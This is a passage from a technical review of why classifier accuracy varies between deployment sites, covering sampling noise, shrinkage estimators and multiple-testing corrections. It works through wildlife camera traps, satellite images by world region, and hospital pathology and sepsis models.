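The same scores are overwhelming evidence of real differences in one case and no clear evidence in the other. A tester who ignores bursts will find differences between sites almost everywhere.

A low Q does not show that all sites are equally good. Herlihy and colleagues make this point about a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. They detected no variation between groups in the share of returning patients the model missed, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small to tell. Q is also poor at finding a single bad site. If 47 sites had 80% accuracy and one had 64%, with 100 independent images each, Q would average about 63 and would miss the problem more often than not.

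Lum and colleagues found that an ordinary bootstrap gives unreliable confidence intervals for the variance between sites, even with Cochran's correction, because each resample adds fresh noise to scores that are already noisy. They instead subtract roughly twice as much as Cochran's correction does. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and true accuracies from 10% to 90%, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without a correction, 68% with Cochran's correction and 95% with the doubled correction. When all groups were equally accurate, the intervals with no correction and those with Cochran's never contained the true variance.

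They also tried the method on a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Judging by the uncorrected intervals, the model's ability to find high earners differed between age groups and between racial groups, but with the double correction the intervals included zero. The oldest age group had only about 15 people, 0.1% of the test set.

### Shrinking noisy estimates towards the mean

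A very low score at a small site is probably partly bad luck, so a better estimate of the site's accuracy usually lies closer to the average. *Shrinkage* makes this adjustment. The usual random-effects model assumes that the true accuracies of the sites follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The estimate for site s is then

μ + B(Aₛ − μ), with B = τ²/(τ² + SEₛ²).

If the site has many images, its standard error is small, so B is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the measured accuracy. With few images, B is close to 0 and the estimate moves most of the way to the mean. The method is called *empirical Bayes* when μ and τ are estimated from the data. One can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance between sites, as in Cochran's correction.

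One site in the table scored 60%, 20 points below the mean. If its images are independent, τ² is 100 − 16 = 84 and B is 0.84. The estimate for the site is then 80 − 0.84 × 20 = 63%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 70%, so the site is clearly worse than average. If the images come in bursts, τ² is 100 − 88 = 12 and B is 0.12. The estimate is then 78%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 84%, so the site may be no worse than average.

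Herlihy and colleagues tested how much shrinkage helps by comparing several estimators on a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients with the results on the full set of about 74,000 hospital admissions. Nearly half of the sample's 32 groups, defined by race, age and gender, had fewer than 25 members, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Empirical Bayes and related methods were substantially more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for small groups.

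Their own method, *structured regression*, predicts a group's score from its characteristics, so the estimate for older Hispanic women, for example, draws on data from other older patients and other Hispanic patients. A separate term for each group allows for departures from this pattern, and a penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones. The method was about as accurate as empirical Bayes, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones but still contained the true score about as often as they should. For cameras, the characteristics might include habitat and the share of photographs taken at night.

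*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to several customers who use the same model. Each customer can improve its own estimates with the others' group averages and sample sizes, without seeing individual records. In one test, the researchers trained an income classifier on Californian data and estimated its error for demographic groups in 50 other US states and territories. Using a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the average error of the estimates and improved them in all but two places. Hospitals that have bought the same diagnostic model could pool summary statistics in this way.

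Shrinkage can hide a site where the model really does perform poorly. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards smaller disparities and could make a model look fairer than it is. They therefore consider it extremely important to look at confidence intervals as well.

Even with intervals, shrinkage may hide a failing site. Suppose a site has a true accuracy of 50%, the mean across sites is 80%, and τ, the standard deviation between sites, is 5 points. The model gets 10 of the site's 20 independent images right. Shrinkage raises the estimate from 50% to 73%, with an interval of 64% to 81%, which excludes the true 50%. This happens because the calculation assumes that site accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, which makes a site 30 points below the mean practically impossible.

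A model that allows for broken sites leads to a different conclusion. Suppose 2% of sites are broken and have 50% accuracy, while the rest have 80%. If a site gets 10 of 20 answers right, the probability that it is broken rises from 2% to 64%. The unadjusted Clopper-Pearson interval, 27% to 73%, also suggests a problem because it excludes 80%.

Abandoning shrinkage would also cause problems, because small sites would then fill the bottom of every ranking through bad luck. Clinical trials face a similar problem when a drug may not work in some subgroup. In simulated trials, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found that shrinkage reduced average error in every scenario and was also better at identifying a subgroup in which the treatment did not work. This is good evidence that shrinkage doesn't generally conceal failures,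 but it could still hide a rare, extreme one. A sensible compromise is to publish both the raw and shrunken estimates and collect more images wherever they disagree. If the site above still scored 50% on 200 independent images, the shrunken estimate would drop to 57%.

### Deciding which sites to flag

Testing each of 48 equally good sites at the 5% level would produce 2.4 false alarms on average, and at least one about 91% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the level for each site to about 0.1%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction when comparing each patient subgroup with all other patients. With the correction, a site in the 48-site example would have to score about 13 points below the 80% average to count as different, or about 31 points below if the images come in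 bursts.

This makes real problems easier to miss. A site with a true accuracy of 70% and 100 independent images would have at most about a 25% chance of being flagged. To raise that chance to 80%, the tester would need about 290 independent images, or nearly 1,600 images if they came in bursts of 10.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/48, the next with 5%/47 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection and never flags fewer sites. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites, which usually lets it flag more. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to all comparisons, including those a user might otherwise leave out of a report.

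When missing a failure does much more harm than raising a false alarm, it may be better to set a low threshold for flagging sites and retest the flagged ones on new images. A site that scored badly by chance will usually recover on the retest, but a site with a real problem will not. The retest should exclude the original images because the site was flagged for its low score on them.

### Noise in the slope at a site

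Testing more models does not make up for a shortage of images. A site's slope is an average over its images, just as the pooled slope is an average over sites. An image has a positive slope if only the better models get it right, a negative slope if only the weaker models do, and a slope of zero if all models do. More models help determine each image's slope, but the site still has the same number of images.

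Suppose the models' ID accuracies are spread evenly from 70% to 90%, and a site has 100 independent images. All models give the same result on 80 of them. The better half of the models is right and the weaker half wrong on 16, and the reverse is true on the other 4. The slope is 0.9, but its standard error is about 0.32, whether there are 30 models or 3,000. The 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.5. If the slope had the same design effect as accuracy in the burst example, the interval would be −0.6 to 2.4.

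With many models, ordinary regression software would report a much smaller error, because it treats each model as separate evidence. To get a realistic interval, a tester can resample the bursts, rescore every model on the same resampled images and refit the line. Even then, differences in trend are hard to establish. If both sites had the standard error above, a slope of 0.9 at one would be barely distinguishable from a flat line at the other.

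A tight linear fit doesn't rule out sampling noise either. If a site's sample happens to contain unusually hard images, all models may score too low there. Their scores can still lie close to a line, so the noise looks like a real difference in level between sites.

Testing two models on the same images makes it easier to tell which is better at a site. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the standard error of a difference is smaller when two models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 images right, another gets 84 of the same 100 right, and they disagree on only six. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, compared with 5.4 if each model had its own 100 images. Comparisons between two sites can't be made more precise this way, because their images are always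 different.

Noise in ID accuracy causes a different problem, because it flattens the slope. Random errors spread the dots out horizontally, so the same rise in OOD accuracy appears to take a larger rise in ID accuracy. The measured slope is approximately the true slope multiplied by

variance of true ID accuracy / (variance of true ID accuracy + variance of the noise).

If the models' true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and the ID test has 200 independent images, a slope of 0.9 could fall to 0.68. With 8,000 images the effect almost vanishes, unless the models are very similar. For example, if their standard deviation is only one point, the slope could still fall to 0.75. The slope could flatten by at most this much, because errors that all models share move every dot sideways by about the same amount and don't change the slope.

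Since the ID scores are the same for every site, noise in them flattens all the site slopes by the same proportion. It can make accuracy at every site seem to depend less on ID accuracy than it does, but it cannot explain why one site's slope is negative or much lower than another's.

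## Wildlife cameras: accuracy at each camera location

Ecologists fix cameras triggered by motion or body heat to trees or posts, where each camera photographs the same small scene for months. Two cameras in the same forest can produce very different pictures. One may point down at an open path and the other through bushes, and animals may pass two metres from one and twenty from the other. At night, some cameras use infrared light and others use a white flash.

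The cameras also differ in which animals they photograph. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, counted the classes at each camera in the iWildCam data. Half of the cameras had fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none had more than 24. One class is "empty", for photographs without an animal, which can be triggered by wind or rising warm air. About a third of the photographs are empty, but the share varies from camera to camera. A model that recognises empty scenes well but confuses antelope species will have high accuracy at a camera often triggered by windblown grass and low accuracy at a waterhole where antelopes gather.

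Because the background at each camera hardly changes and the same animals keep returning, a model can partly learn to identify the species from the scenery. Koh and colleagues suspect this is one reason models do worse at cameras they were not trained on.

### The first tests on unseen cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, demonstrated the problem with 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. (The 1,000 photographs with a reversed trend described earlier came from one camera location in this project.) They trained a classifier on ten cameras, used an eleventh to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other nine. They also tested it on photographs that the ten training cameras took on different days. All the cameras were in one region, so the photographs from the nine new cameras showed mostly the same species against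 new backgrounds.

The model misidentified 19% of the animals at familiar cameras and 41% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped each photograph to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras, so the background cannot fully explain the gap. A crop keeps the lighting, the viewing angle and some of the vegetation. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new cameras, and the researchers concluded that it probably did not cause the drop in accuracy.

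These error rates combine results from the nine new cameras. The classifier could have been somewhat worse at all nine or much worse at three, and a user with a tenth camera would want to know which was the case.

### What the iWildCam score leaves out

iWildCam applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. Another 32 cameras form an OOD validation set for choosing between models, and 48 more, with 42,791 photographs, form the OOD test set. The ID test uses 8,154 photographs that the training cameras took on other days.

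The main score, macro F1, pools each species' photographs from all cameras, so it says nothing about any one camera. A species that a single camera photographed counts as much as one that appears at all 48, which gives cameras with unusual animals a large and hidden influence. Koh and colleagues also report pooled accuracy, and the two scores disagree about which cameras are harder:

| | Training cameras, other days | 32 unseen validation cameras | 48 unseen test cameras |
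|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 75.7% | 62.7% | 71.6% |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The model is nine points less accurate on the validation cameras than on the test cameras, but its macro F1 is higher on the validation cameras. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the validation cameras having fewer empty frames and the two sets containing different species. The choice of cameras therefore affects the results greatly, even with dozens in each set.

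Differences between camera locations also matter when developers choose between models. Irie and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which version of a model to keep during training. The first gave 66.6% accuracy on the validation cameras and the second gave 64.1%. On the test cameras, the first gave 68.6% and the second 69.0%. The difference on the test cameras is small enough to be noise, but the first method's 2.5-point advantage at one set of unseen cameras had disappeared at another.

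The trend across models also depends on the choice of photographs in the ID test. Version 1.0 of the dataset split some bursts between training and ID testing. On that version, the pretrained models of Miller and colleagues formed an almost vertical line on the plot, because nearly all had high ID scores while their scores at unseen cameras varied widely. A model that has seen an animal in one frame can easily recognise it in the next, so the ID test did not separate good models from bad ones. Version 2.0 splits the photographs by date, which restored much of the correlation. Some near-duplicates remain, especially empty frames from the same camera at the same time of day.

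Koh, Miller, Irie and their colleagues all report iWildCam results for whole sets of cameras. Koh and colleagues tried Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the cameras where the model currently does worst. On the test cameras, it lowered macro F1 from 31.0 to 23.9 and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.7%. Because both figures cover all the test cameras together, they don't show whether the method helped the worst ones, which is its purpose.

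### StreamTrap: 546 cameras scored one at a time

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) report accuracy for each camera in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, draws on 17 public datasets and covers 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 usable photographs taken over at least six months. They divided each camera's photographs into periods of about 30 days, or longer where there were few photographs.

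The main model is BioCLIP 2, which was trained to match photographs of organisms with their names and needs no training on a particular camera. Jeon and colleagues gave it a list of the species known to occur at each camera, and it picked the name that best matched each photograph. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for each species, with every species weighted equally. They calculated this score for each period and then averaged it over the periods.

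Mean accuracy over all cameras was 84.3%. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. The remaining 223 presumably lie mostly between 80% and 90%. The mean therefore overstates accuracy at about three cameras in ten.

Sampling noise explains part of this spread. If a camera had five species, with ten independent test photographs of each in each of six periods, the standard error of its score at 80% accuracy would be 2.3 points. If each set of ten came from a single burst, with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the standard error would be 5.4 points. Noise could easily move a camera from 84% to just below 80%, so the count of 162 is approximate. But noise could hardly produce scores around 56%, the lowest among the 20 cameras that Jeon and colleagues examined more closely.

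Accuracy also differs between cameras because some have more possible species than others. A model that guesses at random gets 50% at a camera with two possible species and 10% at a camera with ten, so a longer species list makes the task harder even if the photographs are equally clear. A low score still matters to the camera's owner, but it doesn't always mean that something about the scene causes the errors.

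Accuracy would probably be lower in the field. Jeon and colleagues made the task easier by keeping only photographs with a single species and a confidently detected animal, and by cropping them around the animal. Limiting the species the model could choose from helped even more. At ten randomly chosen cameras, BioCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when it had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark.

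### Why a camera's own photographs may not help

An obvious remedy for a camera with low accuracy is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on labelled photographs from that camera. Jeon and colleagues first tried this under favourable conditions. They trained on photographs from a camera's whole history and tested on held-out photographs from the same months, so the test was ID for that camera. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the untuned one at 214 of the 546 cameras.

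A major reason a model can get worse after training on a camera's photographs is that the camera records only the animals that pass it, so some species appear far more often than others. On average, the two most common species account for about 71% of a camera's photographs, or roughly 4,500 images, while the two rarest have about 49 between them. Ordinary training mostly rewards a model for identifying the common species correctly. With so few examples of the others, the model can memorise those photographs and lose some of its earlier ability to recognise the species. Balanced accuracy reveals this loss because it gives every species equal weight.

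Jeon and colleagues found a better way to fine-tune the model by combining two existing techniques. The first, balanced softmax, raises each species' score during training, with larger increases for species that have more photographs. The model must learn higher scores for rare species to compensate, and the increases are removed at test time. The second, LoRA, keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only small additions to them, which helps preserve what the model had already learned. On 20 cameras, ordinary fine-tuning gave 85.9% accuracy. Balanced softmax alone gave 85.1% and LoRA alone 86.0%, but together they gave 90.3%.

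Across the benchmark, fine-tuning failed to beat the untuned model at 214 cameras without the recipe and at 72 with it. At most of those 72, the loss was no more than five points. It was between five and ten points at 16 cameras, mainly because many photographs were blurred, noisy or badly exposed. It exceeded ten points at six cameras, where the training and test photographs looked very different. One set might be mostly daytime photographs and the other mostly night, because Jeon and colleagues kept each burst together when they split the data. Accuracy can therefore differ between subgroups of photographs even at a single camera.

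The main results leave out rare species, meaning any with fewer than ten photographs in a period. When Jeon and colleagues put these species back into the test at ten cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.1% for the untuned model, and from 88.3% to 66.8% for the model fine-tuned on each camera's whole history with the better recipe. The fine-tuned model was therefore more accurate than the untuned one only when rare species were left out. This is a serious flaw for conservation, because the rare species may be the endangered ones.

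### Change over time at one camera

Because a model in use can only be trained on past photographs, Jeon and colleagues also trained on all the photographs up to a given month and tested on the next month's. Vegetation, weather, light and the animals present all change between months. A species that supplied most of the training photographs may have moved away by the time of the test.

They ran this test on 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of accuracies:

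| | Mean accuracy over 20 cameras | Cameras where it beat the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned BioCLIP 2 | 75.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past months | 53.2% | 0 |
| Better recipe, past months | 82.2% | 15 |
| Better recipe, whole history | 90.4% | 20 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on past months lowered accuracy at every camera, and at one it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The better recipe raised mean accuracy by more than six points but lowered accuracy at five cameras, by up to 6.7 points. Four of those five were among the six cameras where the untuned model had been most accurate. Jeon and colleagues write that the recipe "consistently outperforms" the untuned model, which is true of the mean but not of every camera.

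Jeon and colleagues attribute the gap of about eight points between the last two rows mainly to change between months. The newest model is not always the best one for the coming month, perhaps because seasons recur. At 50 other cameras, the recipe gave 79.8% when they always used the newest model and 86.1% when they chose the best current or earlier model for each month. The second figure is an upper limit because they chose each model using the test answers.

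Deciding when to update is difficult too. When updating the model hurt, accuracy was 65.3% with the update and 86.2% without it. When updating helped, accuracy was 89.6% with the update and 64.6% without it. Jeon and colleagues tried two simple rules for predicting whether an update would help, one based on the model's confidence and one on how unfamiliar the new photographs looked. Both chose correctly less than half the time. The model's confidence also predicted its accuracy at a new camera only moderately well.

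### Similar averages across habitats

DeepFaune-SSA, the regional model that Fergus tested in three African countries, had more encouraging results. It finds the animal with a general detector, then identifies it with a classifier trained on 33 kinds of African animal. Its accuracy was 91.3% in the Namibian desert, 89.4% in the Kenyan savanna and 89.7% in the Malawian woodland, although none of its training images came from these three datasets. Fergus takes the small differences as a sign that the model does not depend on the backgrounds of any one habitat.

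The other models in his comparison suggest that such even results are not guaranteed. YOLOv10x, which was trained on the same regional data but finds and identifies animals in a single step, scored 64.3% in the desert and 48.8% in the woodland. A better design can evidently remove much of the difference between habitats.

Each habitat figure is an average over many photographs from one country, so it can hide differences between cameras. In StreamTrap, for example, the counts above imply a standard deviation between cameras of roughly nine points. Yet dividing the 546 cameras at random into three groups of 182 would typically produce highest and lowest group averages only about one point apart. The three habitats could therefore differ by only 1.9 points even if accuracy varied widely between cameras.

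The confidence intervals don't show whether accuracy really differs between cameras either. Fergus calculated the Malawi interval given earlier by resampling whole cameras, and it corresponds to a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the 9,056 photographs were split equally among 100 cameras, the cameras' measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about eight points. With about 90 photographs per camera, either bursts or real differences between cameras could produce nearly all of that spread.

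The model's errors give some reason to expect real differences in accuracy between cameras. Many of the most common errors were confusions between similar species, such as impala and common duiker, in infrared photographs taken at night. A camera that mainly photographs those species after dark would probably have below-average accuracy. Fergus also limited each dataset to 1,000 photographs per species, so the mix of species in the test data differs from what any camera would record. He notes that overall accuracy depends on this mix and considers accuracy on each species a better guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

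### Levels and trends

StreamTrap is strong evidence that accuracy levels differ between cameras, since the same untuned model is much less accurate at some than at others. It does not test whether trends differ. Jeon and colleagues compared BioCLIP 2 with CLIP, an older general-purpose model that averaged 72.3% over the cameras, but two models are too few to establish a slope at each camera. The fine-tuning results don't establish one either, because they compare models adapted to one camera rather than a range of models with different ID accuracy.

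The iWildCam data would allow a direct test because each photograph is labeled with the camera that took it. Miller and colleagues trained 197 models on the data, and anyone with those models' predictions could group them by camera and fit a line for each. Most of those lines would be very uncertain. The median camera has 194 photographs. If those were independent, the slope of 0.9 in the earlier example would have a standard error of about 0.23. If they came in bursts of ten, the standard error would be more than 0.5, so only cameras with thousands of photographs could reliably show a flat or falling trend.

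## Satellite images: accuracy in each world region

A world region has far more test images than a wildlife camera, so it is easier to tell whether accuracy in a region rises as models improve. In the FMoW satellite data, accuracy rises even in the region where models do worst.

The original FMoW collection has over a million images from more than 200 countries. Koh and colleagues used about 142,000 of them, each showing a place in one of the 62 categories, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The training set has 76,863 images and the ID test set has 11,327, all from 2002 to 2013. The OOD test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every set, but no location appears in both training and testing.

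### Accuracy by region

Koh and colleagues trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, three times and averaged the results:

| | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID test (2002–2013) | 69.1% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.9% | 59.7% |
| OOD test (2016–2018) | 32.3% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Change in points | −36.8 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −2.8 | −10.8 | −6.7 |

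(The 32.8% and 55.3% given earlier for Africa and the Americas differ from these figures by less than the usual variation between training runs.)

The four other regions average about 56% on the OOD test, and the pooled figure is 53.0%, which implies that Africa supplies roughly 12% of the images, or about 2,600. Because that share is small, Africa's 37-point drop lowers the pooled score only modestly.

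Chance could not plausibly produce a gap this large, even though FMoW often has several images of the same place. With the design effect of 5.5 from the burst example, the standard error for Africa would still be only about 2.2 points.

On images from before 2013, the model was about eight points more accurate in Africa than in the Americas. Koh and colleagues found a large regional gap only on images from later years. The gap was already visible on a validation set from 2013 to 2016, where the model had 59.5% accuracy overall and 48.9% in its worst region.

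A shortage of training images alone does not explain the regional differences in OOD accuracy, because Oceania has the fewest training images and the highest OOD accuracy. A bar chart by Koh and colleagues shows far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from the other regions. Pooled ID accuracy is only 1.3 points above the European figure, so Africa and Oceania, both at 69% or more, can supply at most about 12% of the ID test images between them. If the training set has a similar mix, the two regions have at most about 9,300 training images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's buildings and roads look more like those of the regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period.

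They also point to the mix of categories. Africa has many more single residential units than other regions and far fewer recreational facilities. This difference alone cannot explain why Africa was easy to classify before 2013 and hard afterwards, unless the African mix also changed. Koh and colleagues found no comparably large change in the mix over time, but they compared totals for whole periods, where a change confined to Africa would hardly show up. They also checked whether a new satellite sensor, in use from 2014, caused the decline. Accuracy fell gradually rather than dropping when the sensor arrived, so they looked to other factors.

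When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with an equal number from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region on the OOD test rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. The difference between worst-region accuracy on the ID and OOD tests fell from 26.0 points to 8.3. (Their text gives 16.3 instead of 8.3, but 16.3 is the gain in OOD accuracy.) With the original training images, Africa's own drop between the two tests was larger than 26.0 points, because the worst region on the ID test was usually Europe.

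### The trend in the worst region

The tight trend that Miller and colleagues found for the worst region (R² of at least 0.98) covers models ranging from random forests to networks pretrained on ImageNet, excluding those with less than 10% accuracy. Separating the results by region thus reveals a large difference in accuracy, but better models still do better in the worst region. This is an exception to the concern that pooled trends hide sites where better models do no better.

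The worst-region trend also held across different model settings, lengths of training and numbers of training images, down to 1,000 images. The paper reports only that this trend's R² was above 0.91, so the scatter around it could be up to 30% of the original spread. For average accuracy, R² was above 0.99, which allows scatter of up to 10%.

Models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate but stayed on the line, unlike on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet photographs makes a model better at handling different viewpoints, which is of little use when every picture is taken from above. They also tested CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web, by training a new final layer for the satellite task. It also stayed close to the line.

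Whether the gap between regions will close cannot be determined from a high R². The DenseNet has 59.7% ID accuracy, 32.3% accuracy in Africa and about 56% elsewhere. Starting from these results, the table shows how accuracy in Africa would change with a slope of 1 and with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, assuming a slope of 1 elsewhere. The slopes are invented, and the higher accuracies in the table are far above the DenseNet's.

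| ID accuracy | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions, slope 1 | 56% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Africa, slope 1 | 32% | 55% | 72% | 83% |
| Africa, slope 0.7 | 32% | 48% | 60% | 70% |

Models could lie exactly on either African line, giving an R² of 1. With a slope of 1, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 11, but the number of errors for African users would rise from about one and a half times that for users elsewhere to nearly three times. With a slope of 0.7, the gap widens to 29 points, then returns to 24 when ID accuracy reaches 95%. To reach 90% accuracy in Africa, a model would need 97.7% ID accuracy with a slope of 1 and 99.7% with a slope of 0.7.

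Adding newer training images seems a much easier way to improve worst-region accuracy than raising ID accuracy. It raised worst-region accuracy by 16 points, while ID accuracy fell from 59.7% to 59.0%. With a slope of 1, a model trained only on the old images would need about 75% ID accuracy to do as well. The later images are no longer OOD for the retrained model, but that doesn't matter if the goal is a reliable map of Africa.

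The tight line is also less useful than it seems for choosing between good models, because R² depends on how much the models' accuracies vary. Suppose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, as they might in a collection that runs from random forests to modern networks. If the line has a slope of 1 and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 0.07, R² is 0.98. Among the best models alone, the standard deviation of ID accuracy might be only 0.1. With the same scatter, R² would then be 0.67, and the model with the highest ID accuracy might well not be the best one for Africa.

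In the experiment described earlier, Sanyal and colleagues artificially reversed the trend on FMoW by combining a link between region and label with memorised label errors.

### Smaller units than continents

Africa has more than 50 countries, and averaging accuracy over them can tighten a trend just as averaging over 48 cameras can. The worst-region trend is therefore good evidence about Africa as a whole but much weaker evidence about a single country such as Chad or Kenya.

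FMoW has too few images to measure accuracy precisely in most countries. If the 2,600 or so African test images were spread evenly over 50 countries, each country would have about 52. The standard error of a country's accuracy would then be at least six points, and more if several images show the same place. The African images also average only about 42 for each of the 62 categories, which is too few to measure accuracy for one category in one country.

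Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, divided the FMoW images by country, ignoring the dates. They kept 152,196 images from 25 countries that had plenty of data in most categories. For each pair of countries, they trained a model on each country's images, tested both on the second country's images, and calculated the imported model's loss in accuracy relative to the local one. If the local model had 60% accuracy and the imported one 45%, the loss would be 25%.

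They then asked which measure of the difference between two countries best predicts this loss. Geographic distance predicted it poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 in absolute value. Similarity between the images did better, at 0.46. The best measure, at 0.65, used only coordinates, passed through GeoCLIP, a model that had learned from geotagged photographs what different places look like. Neighbouring countries can evidently be quite different for a satellite model, which is a reason to distrust continental averages.

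Each of these models was trained on images from a single country, so the results do not show how accurate one global model is in each country. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out countries with too few images for training, which are the ones where a shortage of data is most likely to cause problems.

Accuracy may also differ between regions because the things photographed differ. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (2026) checks this for a related task, reconstructing buildings in three dimensions, by comparing buildings of the same architectural type across regions. Regional gaps remained among buildings of the same type. They also remained in the most accurate of the three models tested, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

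Finer divisions can produce gaps that are not there. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), which tests how well language models answer geographical questions, compares results by income and by population density. On a sample of 4,979 questions, all four models did better on densely populated places in every condition tested. On a larger and more balanced set of 41,540 questions, that gap shrank to 0.2 points or less for three models and 1.1 points for the fourth. The gap between richer and poorer places persisted, at 1.1 to 3.1 points. The smaller sample had a different mix of places from the full benchmark, and adding more questions with the same mix would not have corrected that.

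Another approach ignores borders and tests whether errors cluster on the map. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a benchmark that includes 53,041 FMoW images. The researchers measure how strongly correct and incorrect answers group together around many points, then subtract the score they get when the answers are shuffled among the locations. Without this correction, a model that is wrong almost everywhere would appear to be biased. The method can detect an area of poor accuracy that covers part of a country or crosses a border, but users would still need the map to see which places are affected. On everyday photographs, Wongso and colleagues found that some more accurate models had more clustered errors.

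### Satellite foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which learns from many unlabelled satellite images before being trained for a particular task. Repeating the analysis of Miller and colleagues for these models would require scores for many of them on the same images, separated by region. Current practice is far from this, according to *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of 152 papers. The benchmarks differ in geographic coverage, resolution, category definitions and label quality, so the difference between two published scores may have little to do with the models.

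In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) tested whether a foundation model works better in Africa if it is pretrained on more images from Africa. They pretrained the same model, SatMAE, on about 700,000 images from one continent at a time, or on an equal mix from six. They then trained a simple classifier on top, using a small set of labelled FMoW locations with equal numbers from each continent. These images had lower resolution and were sorted into 20 categories, so the accuracies are not comparable with those above.

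| Images used for pretraining | Simple classifier on top | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Europe only | 33% | 66% |
| Equal mix of six continents | 23% | 54% |
| Africa only | 15% | 30% |
| None | 12% | 22% |

Pretraining on European images also gave the best results on test sets from single continents, and matching the pretraining images to the test continent did not produce the best model. Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy was only weakly related to the variety of continents, climates and land cover in the pretraining data, but strongly related to the variety of pixel values within each image.

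This is consistent with the gain that Koh and colleagues got from newer images. Their images were labelled and came from the same period as the test, so the model could learn what each category looked like at that time. Kaur and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images used in the first stage of training. The evidence therefore better supports adding recent labelled images from a region where accuracy lags. Adding unlabelled images just because they come from that region may not help.

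## Hospitals: why one medical model performs differently at each site

A medical model may perform worse at another hospital because the images look different, the patients are different, the rule for deciding who counts as ill is different, or the model should raise an alarm at a different score. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

### Scanners and stains

Laboratories stain tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the colours vary between laboratories. Miller and colleagues attribute most of the difference between hospitals in Camelyon17 to staining and imaging. They trained 461 models to detect tumour on 302,436 tissue patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test patches come from another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

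Models with 95% in-distribution (ID) accuracy ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at the unseen hospital. The ID test may have been too easy to reveal these differences. Its 33,560 patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so a model could score well by learning how those slides look.

Miller and colleagues tried several changes to see what would tighten the trend:

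| Training method | R², single training runs | R², mean of ten runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Colour augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Stopping early, judged by ID accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| Stopping early, judged by separate OOD data | – | 0.46 |

Colour augmentation randomly alters the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals. It raised both R² and average accuracy at the unseen hospital. The ten test slides stayed the same, so their small number cannot fully explain the loose trend. Many of the models must have relied on colours that changed at the new hospital.

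Random variation between training runs does not explain the standard result, because averaging ten runs left R² unchanged. Averaging did help with colour augmentation, but a hospital installs one trained model, and single runs still varied widely at the unseen hospital. All the models trained with colour augmentation had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether the tight trend would extend to less accurate models. For single runs, early stopping based on ID accuracy worked about as well as colour augmentation, and Miller and colleagues do not establish why.

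### Patient mix and disease rate

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, and guessing gives 0.5.)

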